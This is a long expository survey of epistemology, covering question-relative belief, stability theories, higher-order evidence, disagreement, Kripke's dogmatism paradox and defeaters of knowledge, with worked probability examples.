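A coarser question avoids this result but can lead to another. In a case that goes back to Ian Hacking, a deck is fair with probability 0.2, and otherwise it is one of 52 equally likely trick decks, each containing only copies of a different card. The question is which of the 53 decks it is. The fair deck is 13 times as probable as any particular trick deck, so with a ratio of 3, the person believes that the deck is fair. Whatever card she draws, the matching trick deck then has a probability of 0.8, four times that of the fair deck, so she believes that the deck is not fair. She could have predicted this change before drawing. It cannot happen on Goodman and Salow's theory if the threshold is above one half, because a proposition that will be improbable whatever card she draws is already improbable before the draw.

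### The choice of question

Goodman and Salow's theory avoids beliefs with low probabilities, but what a person believes under it depends heavily on the question. If the question is only whether the computer will turn on, its owner believes that it will. If the question is also what the screen will show, a blank screen is the most probable answer, so she cannot rule it out.

The choice of question also affects which rules hold. A compatible discovery cannot reverse a belief if it leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining answers unchanged. The card case meets this condition if the question is whether the deck is fair and whether the card will be an ace of spades. The most probable answer, a fair deck and some other card, has a probability of 0.88. The person therefore starts by believing that she won't draw the ace of spades, and drawing it contradicts that belief. Goodman and Salow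 suggest that reversals by compatible news are hard to pin down because people thinking about a particular discovery tend to switch to a question that includes it.

A harder case for the theory involves 101 celebrities on a hike, one of whom has dropped a hiking pole with fingerprints on it. One celebrity always wears a glove on her left hand, another always wears one on his right, and the other 99 wear none. The prints are equally likely to have come from any of the 200 bare hands. If the question is who dropped the pole, the 99 without gloves each have a probability of 0.01, and the two with gloves each have 0.005. With a threshold of 0.99, a photographer who knows all this believes that one of the 99 dropped it. He then learns whether the prints came from a left or a right hand. Either way, 100 people remain, all equally likely, so he can no longer rule anyone out and loses the belief.

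The probability that it was one of the 99 is still exactly 0.99. The photographer has lost this belief even though its probability did not change, and he would have lost it whatever he learned about the hand. On the threshold view he would keep it. Goodman and Salow present the case to illustrate what their theory allows, but it looks more like a problem for the theory, similar to the one that counted against Stalnaker's ordering. They leave open how to determine which question is relevant. To answer that fully, they would have to explain why this photographer should ask who dropped the pole and not simply whether it was one of the two with gloves.

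Unlike the threshold view, the theory satisfies cautious monotony as long as the question stays the same. The commuter can't lose her belief about the train when the bus arrives on time. If the question is about the bus and the train together, she never had that belief, because late trains and late buses were equally common, at ten days each.

Cautious monotony can fail if the question changes as time passes. Suppose someone throws 100 fair coins together until they all land heads at once. An observer may reasonably believe that this will happen neither very soon nor after some enormous number of throws. She believes, for instance, that the first throw will fail. Once it does, the whole range she expects moves one throw later, so she no longer believes that the coins will all land heads by the last throw in her original range. She has lost that belief by learning something she already believed.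 The relevant question is how many more throws there will be from *now*, and its answers change with every throw.

### Stable beliefs that follow conditionalization

The stability rule tracks conditionalization if people reapply it to their new probabilities each time they learn something. Preservation then holds, provided that all the evidence consists in ruling out answers. This is because a belief that would withstand any compatible evidence will also withstand any such evidence that arrives later.

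But the policy does not satisfy all of AGM, because it can give people too many new beliefs. Suppose that a parcel will come on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the threshold for stability is one half. The strongest stable proposition is that it will come on Monday or Tuesday. "Monday" alone is not stable, since its probability is not above one half. If the recipient learns that the parcel won't come on Wednesday, which she already believed, the probability of Monday rises to 0.625, and she now believes it will come then. Under AGM, she could add only what follows from her old beliefs and what she has learned. The Humean thesis would let her keep only her original belief and so satisfy AGM, but her new beliefs would then depend on more than her new probabilities.

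Reasoning by cases fails as well. Suppose a letter is equally likely to come from Paris or Rome, and 60 percent of the letters from each city are bills. If the question is where the letter comes from and whether it is a bill, the four answers have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. No proposition that rules out any of them is stable, so the recipient has no opinion about whether the letter is a bill. Yet she would believe that it was a bill if she learned that it came from Paris, and also if she learned that it came from Rome.

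For a finite number of possibilities, Mierzewski proves exactly when a complete list of what a person would believe after each possible discovery could come from some assignment of probabilities, using the stability rule and conditionalization. Ranking the possibilities by plausibility cannot produce every list that meets these conditions, because any such ranking allows reasoning by cases. The conditions instead involve complicated comparisons between combinations of possibilities, which Mierzewski describes as implicitly encoding some of the probabilities. Someone who revised her beliefs this way without using numbers would therefore still have to keep track of much of the information in the numbers.

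## Evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty

The theories discussed so far concern what a person should conclude from her evidence, and they assume that she works this out correctly. But she can also get evidence that she has made a mistake in doing so. *Higher-order evidence* is evidence about whether a person has correctly assessed her other evidence, which philosophers call *first-order evidence*.

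*Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (Christensen 2016) describes Carmen, who learns two facts from an impeccable source. Karla went to a party if and only if Kayla didn't, and either Kayla went or the twins Layla and Lola both went. Carmen concludes that if Layla didn't go, neither did Karla. She is right, because if Layla didn't go, the twins did not both go, so Kayla went and Karla didn't. Then Carmen learns that someone slipped her a drug before she started. The drug makes people get 20 percent of such problems wrong while they feel perfectly clear-headed, and she has made mistakes at that rate when she has taken it before. It seems she should now be less sure of her conclusion, although she made no mistake.

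The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the person being aware of it. Because pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time, it would be reckless for her to head out over the Pacific.

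### How this differs from undercutting

When the factory visitor learned about the red lamps, she could still say she had been rational to believe the widget was red. But if Carmen takes the news about the drug seriously, she must doubt whether her belief was ever rational. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) calls this the retrospective aspect of higher-order defeat in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*.

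The news also matters only to Carmen. A sober friend who knows everything she does, including that she took the drug, has no reason to doubt the conclusion. News of red lamps, by contrast, affects anyone judging the widget by its look.

The deepest difference is that Carmen's premises entail her conclusion, so no further fact can make the conclusion false while they are true. The drug casts no doubt on the premises either. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, infers that she must "bracket" her original reasons, or set them aside at least in part. Otherwise she could argue that because her conclusion is true and she reached it, the drug did not mislead her this time. Drugged people who had reached wrong answers could argue the same way with equal confidence.

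The same thing can happen when the evidence doesn't entail the conclusion. Suppose a juror has overwhelming evidence that Jocko is a murderer. If she learns that Jocko has an identical twin, her total evidence no longer supports his guilt so strongly, and she can follow it without reservation. If she learns instead that she has taken a drug that distorts judgments about explanations, the evidence still supports his guilt, but she can't trust herself to weigh it. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) examine how far accounts of higher-order defeat also fit successful cross-examination in court.

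### Why conditionalization leaves no room for the doubt

Let E be Carmen's two premises, C her conclusion, and D the fact that she took the drug. Since E entails C, C is true whenever E and D are both true, so P(C | E and D) = 1 no matter how strong the drug is. The probability axioms give every logical truth, including "if E, then C", a probability of 1, and conditionalizing on D cannot lower it.

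An ideal conditionalizer would even become confident that the drug had not affected her. In Christensen's 2010 version of the case, 80 percent of people are susceptible to the drug, and they almost always get simple logic puzzles wrong. Suppose susceptible people get 1 percent of the puzzles right and immune people get them all right. Someone who is certain of the correct answer and knows she gave it should raise her probability of being immune from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 0.96.

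Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that an ideally rational person would be certain of every logical truth. Christensen replies that even a perfect reasoner can receive misleading evidence that she is imperfect, and that ignoring it would be irrational. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, also denies that ideal rationality requires certainty about all logical facts. Whoever is right about ideal reasoners, the probability axioms cannot represent Carmen's doubt, because they assign probability 1 to the claim she doubts. This is one reason why Dutant and Littlejohn look for an account of defeaters that does not require them to lower probabilities.

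When the evidence does not entail the conclusion, the confidence a person should have after learning it can differ from the conditional probability she assigned beforehand. On Sunday, a scientist thinks that if tomorrow's experiment gives a certain result, her hypothesis is very probably true, whether or not somebody drugs her coffee on Monday. On Monday she learns that the experiment gave that result and that her coffee contained a drug that distorts scientific judgment. She should not now be confident in the hypothesis, although her conditional probability for it on Sunday was high. Learning that a power surge had upset her instrument would not create this mismatch, because on Sunday she could have assigned the hypothesis a lower probability given both the result and a surge.

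Christensen at first thought this was a counterexample to conditionalization. He withdrew the claim because on Monday the scientist also learns what day it is, and therefore that she is drugged *now*. It is unclear how to conditionalize on facts about one's place in time. Elmitt (2026) argued in a conference talk that the apparent breakdown of Bayesian rules comes from confusing two kinds of higher-order evidence. A real breakdown would be widespread if, as Brian Hedden and Kevin Dorst have argued, almost all evidence is partly higher-order.

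### Lowering confidence to one's expected reliability

In Christensen's *simple thermometer model*, Carmen treats her first opinion like an instrument reading. She ignores her reasoning about the party and asks how probable C is, given that someone with her record and this drug in her blood became confident of it. Since she is right 80 percent of the time, her confidence should fall to about 0.8.

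That figure is right only if such conclusions are true about as often as they are false. Suppose instead that only 1 in 10 of the conclusions Carmen considers follows from the evidence, and that she misjudges 20 percent of those that follow and 20 percent of those that don't. Of 100 conclusions, she will accept 8 of the 10 that follow and 18 of the 90 that don't, so the probability that a conclusion she accepts does follow is only 8/26, or about 0.31. Higher-order evidence can also raise confidence. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and then learns that wishful thinking distorts her forecasts, she should raise that figure if she is planning a picnic and so hopes for dry weather.

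The best argument for calibration is that people who ignore their own unreliability do worse as a group. Suppose that 100 people in Carmen's position each reach an answer, and 80 are right. Each person's inaccuracy can be measured by squaring the difference between her confidence in her answer and the answer's truth value, which is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. If everyone is certain, the total inaccuracy is 20. If everyone has a confidence of 0.8, it is 80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64 = 16, the lowest total possible when everyone has the same confidence.

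But the 80 who reasoned correctly would have been more accurate had they stayed certain, since a person who was always certain of what the premises entail would have an inaccuracy of zero. Miriam Schoenfield's explanation, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. For example, someone who must leave at 10:30 but always runs late does best to plan to leave at 10. Sophie Horowitz objects that, by this standard, "have a sandwich before reasoning" might be an excellent plan, even though rationality doesn't require it.

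Thomas Kelly raises another objection, which concerns people who reason badly. Dan has Carmen's premises and has taken the same drug, but he becomes nearly certain that C is *false*. He then allows for the drug and lowers his confidence that C is false to 0.8. He has followed the model, yet it is not rational for him to be 80 percent confident that C is false when his premises entail C.

Christensen's *idealized thermometer model* therefore starts from the level of confidence that the first-order evidence actually supports, regardless of what the person first thought, and adjusts it for her expected reliability. On this model, Dan's final opinion is unwarranted. The model also applies to someone who hears about the drug before seeing the puzzle and so never forms a first opinion. Dan can't tell that he needs to start again from a different level of confidence, but this is a weak objection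 to the model because people can unknowingly break any requirement to assess evidence correctly.

### Letting the original evidence decide

Lasonen-Aarnio argues that no consistent theory can let higher-order evidence defeat beliefs without limit. Suppose a correct rule of reasoning requires Carmen to believe C because her premises entail it. When she gets evidence that her reasoning is faulty, she still has the premises, so the rule still applies. If that evidence also defeats her belief, another correct rule requires her to give it up, so she must both believe C and not believe it.

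One response is to write exceptions into the first rule, such as "unless there is evidence that one has misapplied it". But Carmen might get evidence that she has misapplied the amended rule, and the same problem would arise for every further amendment. An "Über-rule", which assigned the right response to every possible situation, would avoid this problem by definition. Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that anyone could state such a rule in finitely many words or use it as a guide.

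Another response is to accept that Carmen faces a dilemma in which she breaks a correct rule whatever she does. Christensen believes that lowering her confidence is the better choice, but this is hard to explain without ranking the rules, and evidence can cast doubt on the ranking too. Either some highest rule is immune to doubt or the rankings go on forever. If some rule has to be immune, it is unclear why the ordinary rules of inference should not be immune as well.

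Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can remain rational despite strong evidence that it is not. She agrees that Carmen would be open to criticism for staying certain. Carmen would be *unreasonable*, because the habit of ignoring such evidence tends to lead people away from truth and knowledge, even though it does no harm in her case.

Christensen grants that an Über-rule might exist but denies that it would remove the conflict. A person may have to break a promise to relieve suffering, and a moral rule could specify when, but keeping promises would still be valuable. Likewise, something is lost when Carmen cannot fully believe what logic supports, even if holding back is her best response. In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee replies that Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument does not apply to every theory of higher-order defeat.

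Her argument is strong against the claim that evidence of a flaw *always* defeats a belief, but weaker against the modest claim that such evidence defeats Carmen's belief. People reason well enough with the generalization "birds fly", though nobody could list all its exceptions, so the lack of a complete list does not show that a particular exception is mistaken.

### Believing something while thinking the belief irrational

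If the first-order evidence still settles what Aisha should believe about her fuel, what should she think about her own reasoning? Michael Titelbaum holds that a rational person cannot be mistaken about what rationality requires of her. On a view like his, Aisha should keep believing that her calculation was sound. Critics find this dogmatic, because she has good evidence that she may be impaired.

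*Level-splitting* avoids the dogmatism by applying each piece of evidence to the belief it is most directly about. The gauges and maps determine her opinion about the fuel, and the altitude determines her opinion about her reasoning. If the evidence of impairment is strong enough, she should be confident that she has enough fuel and also that this confidence is probably irrational. Philosophers call this combination *epistemic akrasia*, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. Lasonen-Aarnio's position allows it, and she points out that someone can have reason to think a rule is flawed without being required to stop following it.

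Horowitz objects that if this combination is rational once, it is rational many times, and Aisha can then use it to prove her own reliability. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the altitude has impaired her, that impaired pilots are right half the time, and that unimpaired pilots are always right. She makes ten calculations, all correct, and stays nearly certain of each answer. She also knows which answers she gave, so she concludes that she got ten out of ten. An impaired pilot would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing that. Her odds of being impaired therefore fall from 9:1 to about 9:1,024, or less than 1 percent, although she has not independently checked any of her answers.

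This is a serious problem for level-splitting. Replying that Aisha has bad intellectual habits is not enough, because every step uses beliefs the level-splitter counts as rational. The problem does not arise on the calibration view. Her confidence in each answer would be no higher than her expected reliability, so she would have no reason to think she had done unusually well.

But the objection does not show that all akrasia is irrational. Timothy Williamson describes an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. Chloe can see roughly where it points. Suppose that, wherever the hand is, her evidence supports a probability of 0.5 for its true position and 0.25 for each neighbouring one. The hand is at 20 minutes, and she rightly gives that position a probability of 0.5. If the hand were at 19 or 21, though, the rational probability for 20 would be only 0.25. She thinks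 there is a 0.5 chance that it is at 19 or 21, so the rational probability she expects for 20 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. Her probability of 0.5 is therefore rational even though she expects it to be higher than her evidence supports.

Chloe should still not lower her confidence that the hand is at 20 to 0.375. If she learned that the rational confidence was 0.5, she would know that the hand was at 20, and if she learned that it was 0.25, she would know that the hand was elsewhere. She can predict how what is rational for her to believe will differ from what is true. Aisha's case is different, because learning that her confidence was irrational would give her a reason to doubt that she had enough fuel.

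The calibration view itself leads to akrasia in extreme cases. Suppose that Elena has taken a drug that nearly always makes people reach the opposite of the right conclusion. Carmen's premises seem to Elena to entail C, so she becomes confident that C is false. The idealized model requires this, because it takes the strong support that the premises really give C and reverses it. But Elena now thinks that the premises support not-C, and if they did, the model would require her to be confident of C. If she accepts the model, she must therefore regard her own opinion as irrational but probably accurate. Christensen argued in 2016 that she should keep that opinion, preferring accuracy to rationality. In *Epistemic Akrasia*, he argues more generally that akrasia itself is not what is wrong with typical akratic beliefs.

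### Disagreement between equals

Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been right equally often in past disagreements. The disagreement gives both higher-order evidence, since at least one has made a mistake. According to *conciliatory* views, each should become less confident.

Suppose two diners are each right 90 percent of the time, independently of each other. Over 100 dinners, both will be right about 81 times, only the first 9 times, only the second 9 times, and neither once. They will disagree at most 19 times, and each will be right in 9 of those cases, so when they disagree, each answer has a probability of about 0.47. Adam Elga's *equal weight view*, from *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), generalizes this. It holds that the probability a person gives to being right after a disagreement should equal the probability she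 would have given, before thinking the problem through, to being right in such a disagreement.

Suppose the correct share is $43. If the figures on the bill determine what each friend should believe, the friend who got $43 can stay confident and the other should change her mind. On a level-splitting view, the friend who got $43 can be confident in that answer while thinking it about as likely as not that she has miscalculated.

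Not all disagreement calls for bracketing one's own reasoning. If two equally good scientists test a drug on different groups of patients and get opposite results, each should lose confidence because the other has extra data, but neither has to set her own reasoning aside. Few philosophers find this case puzzling. Agreement can also be higher-order evidence. Someone who is 98 percent sure and learns that a reliable friend is 97 percent sure should usually become more confident, not settle on a figure between the two.

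### Whether conciliatory views defeat themselves

Philosophers disagree about conciliatory views, so anyone who holds one seems required to become less confident of it. Christensen acknowledged this in an interview with 3:16 and said he suspected he was still a bit more confident of conciliationism than it permits.

According to the charge of self-defeat, such views also give contradictory instructions. In *Conciliatory reasoning, self-defeat, and abstract argumentation*, Knoks imagines a conciliationist who believes in free will. Her equal Milo denies that there is free will, and her equal Evelyn denies conciliationism. Because Milo disagrees, she should give up her belief in free will. But because Evelyn disagrees, she should give up conciliationism. Milo's disagreement then no longer seems to matter, so she may keep her belief in free will.

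Elga's answer is to exempt conciliationism from its own scope. Christensen has described such cases as tragic ones, in which a person must violate some ideal whatever she does. Knoks tries to answer the charge without changing the view, by using default logic and then argument graphs. A simplified graph has four arguments:

| Argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| *View*: there are good reasons to believe conciliationism | Nothing |
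| *Evelyn*: by conciliationism, her disagreement is a reason to give up conciliationism | *View*, *Milo* and itself |
| *Free will*: there are good reasons to believe in free will | Nothing |
| *Milo*: by conciliationism, his disagreement is a reason to give up the belief in free will | *Free will* |

The *Evelyn* argument attacks itself and *Milo* because both rely on conciliationism. In default logic, a loop like this can leave no extension. If a conclusion follows whenever it holds in every extension, then having no extensions means that everything follows, including contradictions. A graph of arguments always has a grounded extension. Here it is empty because each of the four arguments has an attacker, so none is accepted in the first round. The conciliationist therefore believes neither conciliationism nor that there is free will, which is consistent. If we first remove self-defeating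 arguments, as Pollock did, the conciliationist keeps her conciliationism but still gives up her belief in free will.

Knoks argues that, although it may seem odd, she can reasonably give up conciliationism and still conciliate with Milo once degrees of confidence are taken into account. As a simple illustration using averages, suppose that Evelyn's disagreement lowers her confidence in conciliationism to 0.5. Her confidence in free will should be 0.5 if conciliationism is right and stay at 0.9 if conciliationism is wrong. Averaging the two gives 0.7, which is too low for belief if the threshold is 0.8. Conciliationism can therefore affect her other opinions even if she does not believe it.

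This answers the charge of inconsistency better than it answers Lasonen-Aarnio, because another equal could disagree about whether to average. It may also leave the conciliationist akratic, if she keeps following a view she now thinks is probably false. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) still holds that such akrasia can be rational. Ten years earlier, he had defended Elena by appealing to her own opinion that her beliefs were more accurate than rational ones would be. He now argues that such akrasia cannot be defended this way.

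## Misleading evidence and the loss of knowledge

Evidence can be accurate and still lead someone away from the truth. Suppose that Ruth left her car in the school car park this morning and remembers doing so. Just after noon Doug, a reliable colleague, tells her that he watched a truck tow away a car exactly like hers. He is right about what he saw, but the car was someone else's. His report is *misleading evidence*, because it is true but lowers the probability of another truth, that Ruth's car is still in the car park. (The case is adapted from Roy Sorensen's *Epistemic Paradoxes* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.) It seems obvious that Ruth should take the report seriously, but there is an argument that she may ignore it if she knew where her car was.

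### Kripke's dogmatism argument

The philosopher Saul Kripke presented the argument in a 1972 lecture, which he published only in 2011. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes his steps. Let p be the claim that Ruth's car is in the car park at noon. Then:

1. If a person knows that p and knows that p entails q, and concludes q on that basis, then she knows that q. (Philosophers call this principle *closure*.)
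2. That p is true entails that any evidence against p is misleading.
3. Ruth knows that p, and she knows step 2.
4. So, once she draws the conclusion, Ruth knows that any evidence against p is misleading.
5. If someone knows that a certain kind of action will have a certain result, and all that matters to her is avoiding that result, she should resolve now not to act in that way.
6. So Ruth should resolve now not to let any evidence against p influence her.

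In step 5, the action is doubting or denying p because of later evidence, and the result is losing a true belief or gaining a false one. The claim p has to mention a time. Simpson (2024) points out in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* that if someone moves the car at one o'clock and tells its owner, that news is not misleading.

The conclusion is hard to accept because it would allow Ruth to dismiss a call from the towing company, and even the sight of an empty parking space.

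In *Thought, Selections*, Harman (1973) replied that getting new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Ruth meets Doug, she knows that any report of her car being towed would be misleading. After she hears his report, she may no longer know where her car is. If so, she also no longer knows that the report is misleading, so she cannot use that knowledge to justify ignoring Doug.

Sorensen made this reply more exact. Suppose that, out of 100,000 days like this one, Ruth's car is missing on 1,000, and that Doug reports a towing on 500 of those days and on 99 of the other 99,000. Before she meets him, the probability that her car is where she left it is 0.99. If the claim "if Doug reports a towing, his report is misleading" counts as false only when he reports a towing and her car is gone, it is false on 500 days and has a probability of 0.995. But on the 599 days when Doug reports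 a towing, the claim is true on only 99, so its probability is about 0.17. Ruth can know the claim, but if she learns that Doug has reported a towing, she should drop it instead of inferring that his report is misleading. Sorensen calls this kind of knowledge *junk knowledge*.

### What the replies leave unexplained

Kripke replied to Harman that he meant a resolution made in advance. While Ruth still knows where her car is, she can decide to avoid Doug and switch off her phone, so she never gets the evidence that would have destroyed her knowledge.

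Ruth cannot tell whether she is one of the people who know. If everyone with her evidence made this resolution, then of every 599 who went on to hear a report like Doug's, 99 would keep a true belief and 500 would keep a false one. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* defends the resolution for people who do know and who care only about having true beliefs. It points out that "should" has an objective sense, in which a sick woman should drink from a cup that contains a cure even if she doesn't know it does. In that sense Ruth should perhaps ignore Doug, but this does not help someone who has only Ruth's evidence decide what to do.

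Bob Beddor answers Kripke differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He holds that it is irrational to intend to do what one foresees will be irrational, and that this rules out planning to avoid counterevidence. His argument relies on I. J. Good's result about the expected value of free evidence, so it doesn't apply where evidence isn't free, and Ruth need not spend every lunch hour checking on her car.

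In *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, Sharon and Spectre accept what Harman says about Ruth after she hears the report. But they object to his claim that, before she hears it, she knows that any evidence against p is misleading. Her only evidence at that point is a memory of parking.

Calling this knowledge junk does not remove the oddity, as a case of John Hawthorne's shows. A football fan reads a correct report in *The Times* that Manchester United won. He trusts *The Guardian* equally and knows that it also reported the match. He deduces from the win that either both papers got the result right or *The Guardian* made a mistake. *The Guardian* did make a mistake, though he doesn't know it. Few people would say that he knew what he deduced. Hawthorne replies that he did, and that people mistake useless knowledge for no knowledge. But as Sharon and Spectre stress, contrary evidence can exist without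 the person's being aware of it. Ruth would at least drop her conditional on hearing from Doug, whereas the fan never sees *The Guardian* and so goes on believing that if the papers differ, the one he happened not to read is wrong.

Sharon and Spectre see the puzzle as a serious challenge to closure. Simpson also rejects step 4. In his example, Elena knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow. She also realizes that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her it was cancelled, she could not reasonably dismiss what he said. Simpson thinks this realization prevents her from knowing that all evidence against the exam would be misleading. If she has deduced that claim from what she knows, his view conflicts with closure as step 1 states it. He also cannot say that she fails to know the claim because it is too improbable, since whatever p entails is at least as probable as p. Anyone who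 rejects step 4 has to say that knowledge requires something besides truth and high probability, and that a person can lose this extra element during a valid deduction.

Evidence too weak to destroy knowledge raises a further problem, because Harman's reply does not apply to it. Suppose someone knows a coin is fair and puts the odds at a million to one against its having two heads. She tosses it five times and gets five heads, which raises the odds of two heads by a factor of 32, to 31,250 to one against. Presumably she still knows the coin is fair and so, by closure, that this run of heads is misleading. Simpson reports that Maria Lasonen-Aarnio uses such cases to pose a dilemma. Either people may ignore weak evidence, which seems dogmatic, or they must sometimes heed evidence they know to be misleading, which she finds bizarre.

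The coin example suggests that the second option is right. If the woman ignores the run and goes back to odds of a million to one, she can do the same after each further run of five heads. After twenty heads in a row, her odds will still be a million to one, when they should be about even. Each run is weak evidence, but all the runs together are strong evidence, and she can find this out only by keeping count of them all.

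Scientists face a similar choice. Robert Millikan measured the elementary electric charge using charged droplets, and he discounted some that gave values far outside the plausible range. Rachel Fraser thinks that purifying data this way is viciously circular. Sorensen replies that a strong body of evidence can show that a weaker one is misleading, and he compares the stray results to pieces from another jigsaw puzzle.

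### Evidence that a person does not have

Doug's report threatens Ruth's knowledge because she hears it. Some philosophers think evidence a person never encounters can also keep her from knowing. In Alvin Goldman's example, Henry drives through a district full of barn façades that look like real barns from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. If he had learned about the façades, he would have had to give up the belief.

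In 1969, Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed a definition of knowledge that fits this judgment. As Hauptli's lecture supplement on their paper explains, they held that a belief whose justification depends on other statements is knowledge if it is true, completely justified and *undefeated*. In its simplest form, the last condition requires that no truth would make the person's belief unjustified if she came to believe that truth.

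Lehrer and Paxson also gave the best-known case against this simple form. Someone sees Tom Grabit hide a library book under his coat and leave. Elsewhere, Tom's mother says that Tom was far away that day and that his identical twin, John, was in the library. If the witness knew what she had said, he would no longer be justified in believing that Tom took the book. But she is a compulsive liar, and John does not exist. Her statement does not seem to prevent the witness from knowing that Tom took the book.

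Harman gives three examples, each in two versions. In his retelling of the theft, a university council hears the case. He judges that the witness knows Tom took the book if everyone at the hearing recognizes Tom's mother as a pathological liar, but not if they take her seriously.

In another case, Donald told you he would spend the summer in Italy, and you saw him off at the airport. He is in Italy, but to deceive you, he has had a friend in San Francisco mail you letters saying he is in San Francisco. The letters are unopened on your table. Harman says you do not know that Donald is in Italy, although you would have known if he had written the letters but never sent them.

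In the third case, Jill reads an accurate eyewitness report that a political leader has been assassinated. Meanwhile, the leader's associates have falsely announced on national television that the bullet killed a secret service agent instead. Everyone except Jill has heard the announcement, and Harman says that she does not know of the assassination. He says she would have known if a saboteur had cut the wire to the transmitter, so that only the associates heard the announcement.

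Harman admits that some readers will have trouble judging these cases. He claims only that people are more inclined to speak of knowledge in one version of each case than in the other. That is modest evidence, and someone who thinks Jill knows in both versions is not obviously mistaken.

The simple condition fails regardless of such judgments. Harman shows that almost every belief has a true defeater. Let h be any true belief with a probability of 0.99, and let k be the true statement of which of a million lottery tickets will win. Then "either k or not-h" is true, because k is. Its probability is just over 0.01, and nearly all of that comes from cases where h is false. Someone who learned only this disjunction should therefore lower the probability of h from 0.99 to about 0.0001. If true defeaters always destroyed knowledge, people could know only what they were certain of.

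Defenders of the definition therefore need a line between genuine and misleading defeaters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several proposals, which give these results when the other conditions for knowledge are met:

| What makes a defeater genuine | Letters on the table | Denial on television | Barn façades |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not depend on a falsehood | Knows | Knows | Does not know |
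| No further truth would restore the original reason | Knows | Knows | Does not know |
| Most people in the community are aware of it | Knows | Does not know | Depends on the community |
| The person could easily get it | Does not know | Does not know | Depends on Henry's chances of finding out |

The proposal about falsehoods gives the right answer in the Grabit case, since the mother's story threatens the witness's belief only if one wrongly assumes that she is honest. But Donald's letters and the television announcement are lies too, so on this proposal you and Jill both know. The proposal about further truths gives the same answers, because the truth that Donald is playing a trick would remove the doubt that his letters raise. It also deals with the lottery disjunction, since adding the winning number returns the probability of h to 0.99. But it must require that the further truth restore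 the person's original reason, not supply a new one. Otherwise "that one is a real barn" would count as such a truth, and Henry would know after all.

The other two proposals come closer to Harman's verdicts, but each has a problem. A test based on what most people in your community are aware of misses Donald's letters, because nobody there has read them. A test based on easy access counts the letters, but it makes knowledge depend on how far someone would have to walk to find misleading evidence. The two proposals at the top of the table draw a more principled line, though accepting either means rejecting Harman's judgments about the letters and the announcement. That seems acceptable, given how uncertain those judgments are.

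Harman could not state the difference. He called whatever destroys knowledge in his cases "undermining evidence one does not possess", and proposed that a person may infer a conclusion only if she also infers that no such evidence exists. In the cases where she lacks knowledge, this second conclusion is false, and Harman held that reasoning cannot yield knowledge if it essentially involves a false conclusion. He supported the proposal with scientific practice, where a good scientist accepts a result only with some reason to think that no undiscovered evidence would undermine it. The proposal traces the lack of knowledge to a false conclusion, but does not specify which unpossessed evidence counts as undermining.

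None of this makes Henry or Jill irrational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they *would* lose their justification if they learned more. Until then, their beliefs fit their total evidence.

### Evidence that a person ought to have

Someone who leaves a letter unopened because she fears its contents seems less justified in her beliefs about its subject than someone who has had no chance to read it. Many philosophers now hold that evidence a person lacks but should have had can make her belief unjustified, and they call such evidence a *normative defeater*.

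Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, distinguish two uses of the term. In one, the person doesn't have the evidence but should have looked for it, as with a letter under a doormat. In the other, due to Jennifer Lackey, the person has the evidence but fails to believe what it supports. In Lackey's example, an optometrist wrongly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. She rejects his diagnosis for no good reason, walks outside and believes that she sees a car accident. Graham and Lyons deny that Lackey's category exists. On Pollock's theory, Alice's case needs no special treatment, because the optometrist's report is part of her evidence and defeats her belief whether or not she accepts it.

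The letter under the doormat is harder for *evidentialists*, who hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on the person's evidence. In *The No Defeater Clause*, Graf (2025) tries to accommodate the case. He distinguishes evidence that a person *could* come to have from evidence that she *should* have had. A letter on her own desk may be both, a letter on a colleague's desk may be only something she could have had, and a letter still at the post office is neither. He proposes that a belief is undefeated if and only if (1) the person has enough evidence that the total relevant evidence, including evidence available to her, supports the belief on balance, and (2) she properly bases her belief on this.

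This explains what is wrong with leaving a letter unopened out of fear. The fear suggests that she has some reason to think the letter counts against her belief, so she lacks good evidence that the relevant evidence as a whole supports it. Clifford's shipowner, who stifled his doubts about his ship, was in much the same position. But if she has every reason to think the envelope contains an advertisement, she can meet Graf's condition even though the letter would change her mind. That seems the right result for rational belief, and it means that what matters is the evidence she already has.

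Other philosophers want a stronger requirement. Simion, for example, treats resistance to easily available evidence as a kind of malfunction in a person's thinking. An evidentialist can agree that people who resist such evidence investigate badly and still say that their beliefs fit the little evidence they have.

### Knowing unreasonably

Harman and Kripke both assumed that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge a person already has. In *Unreasonable knowledge*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2010) challenges this assumption on behalf of *externalists*, who think that knowledge depends on how a belief is connected to the facts and not only on how things seem to the believer. She argues that externalists should take seriously the view that a person can still know something despite strong misleading evidence.

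Suppose a visitor to the widget factory sees a red widget in ordinary light, and an employee tells her, wrongly, that red lamps are lighting it. She stubbornly goes on believing that the widget is red. If she knew this at first because normal vision in good light is reliable, it is hard to say why she would no longer know it. Baker-Hytch and Benton point out that normal vision in good light is about as reliable when combined with ignoring evidence that the light is bad.

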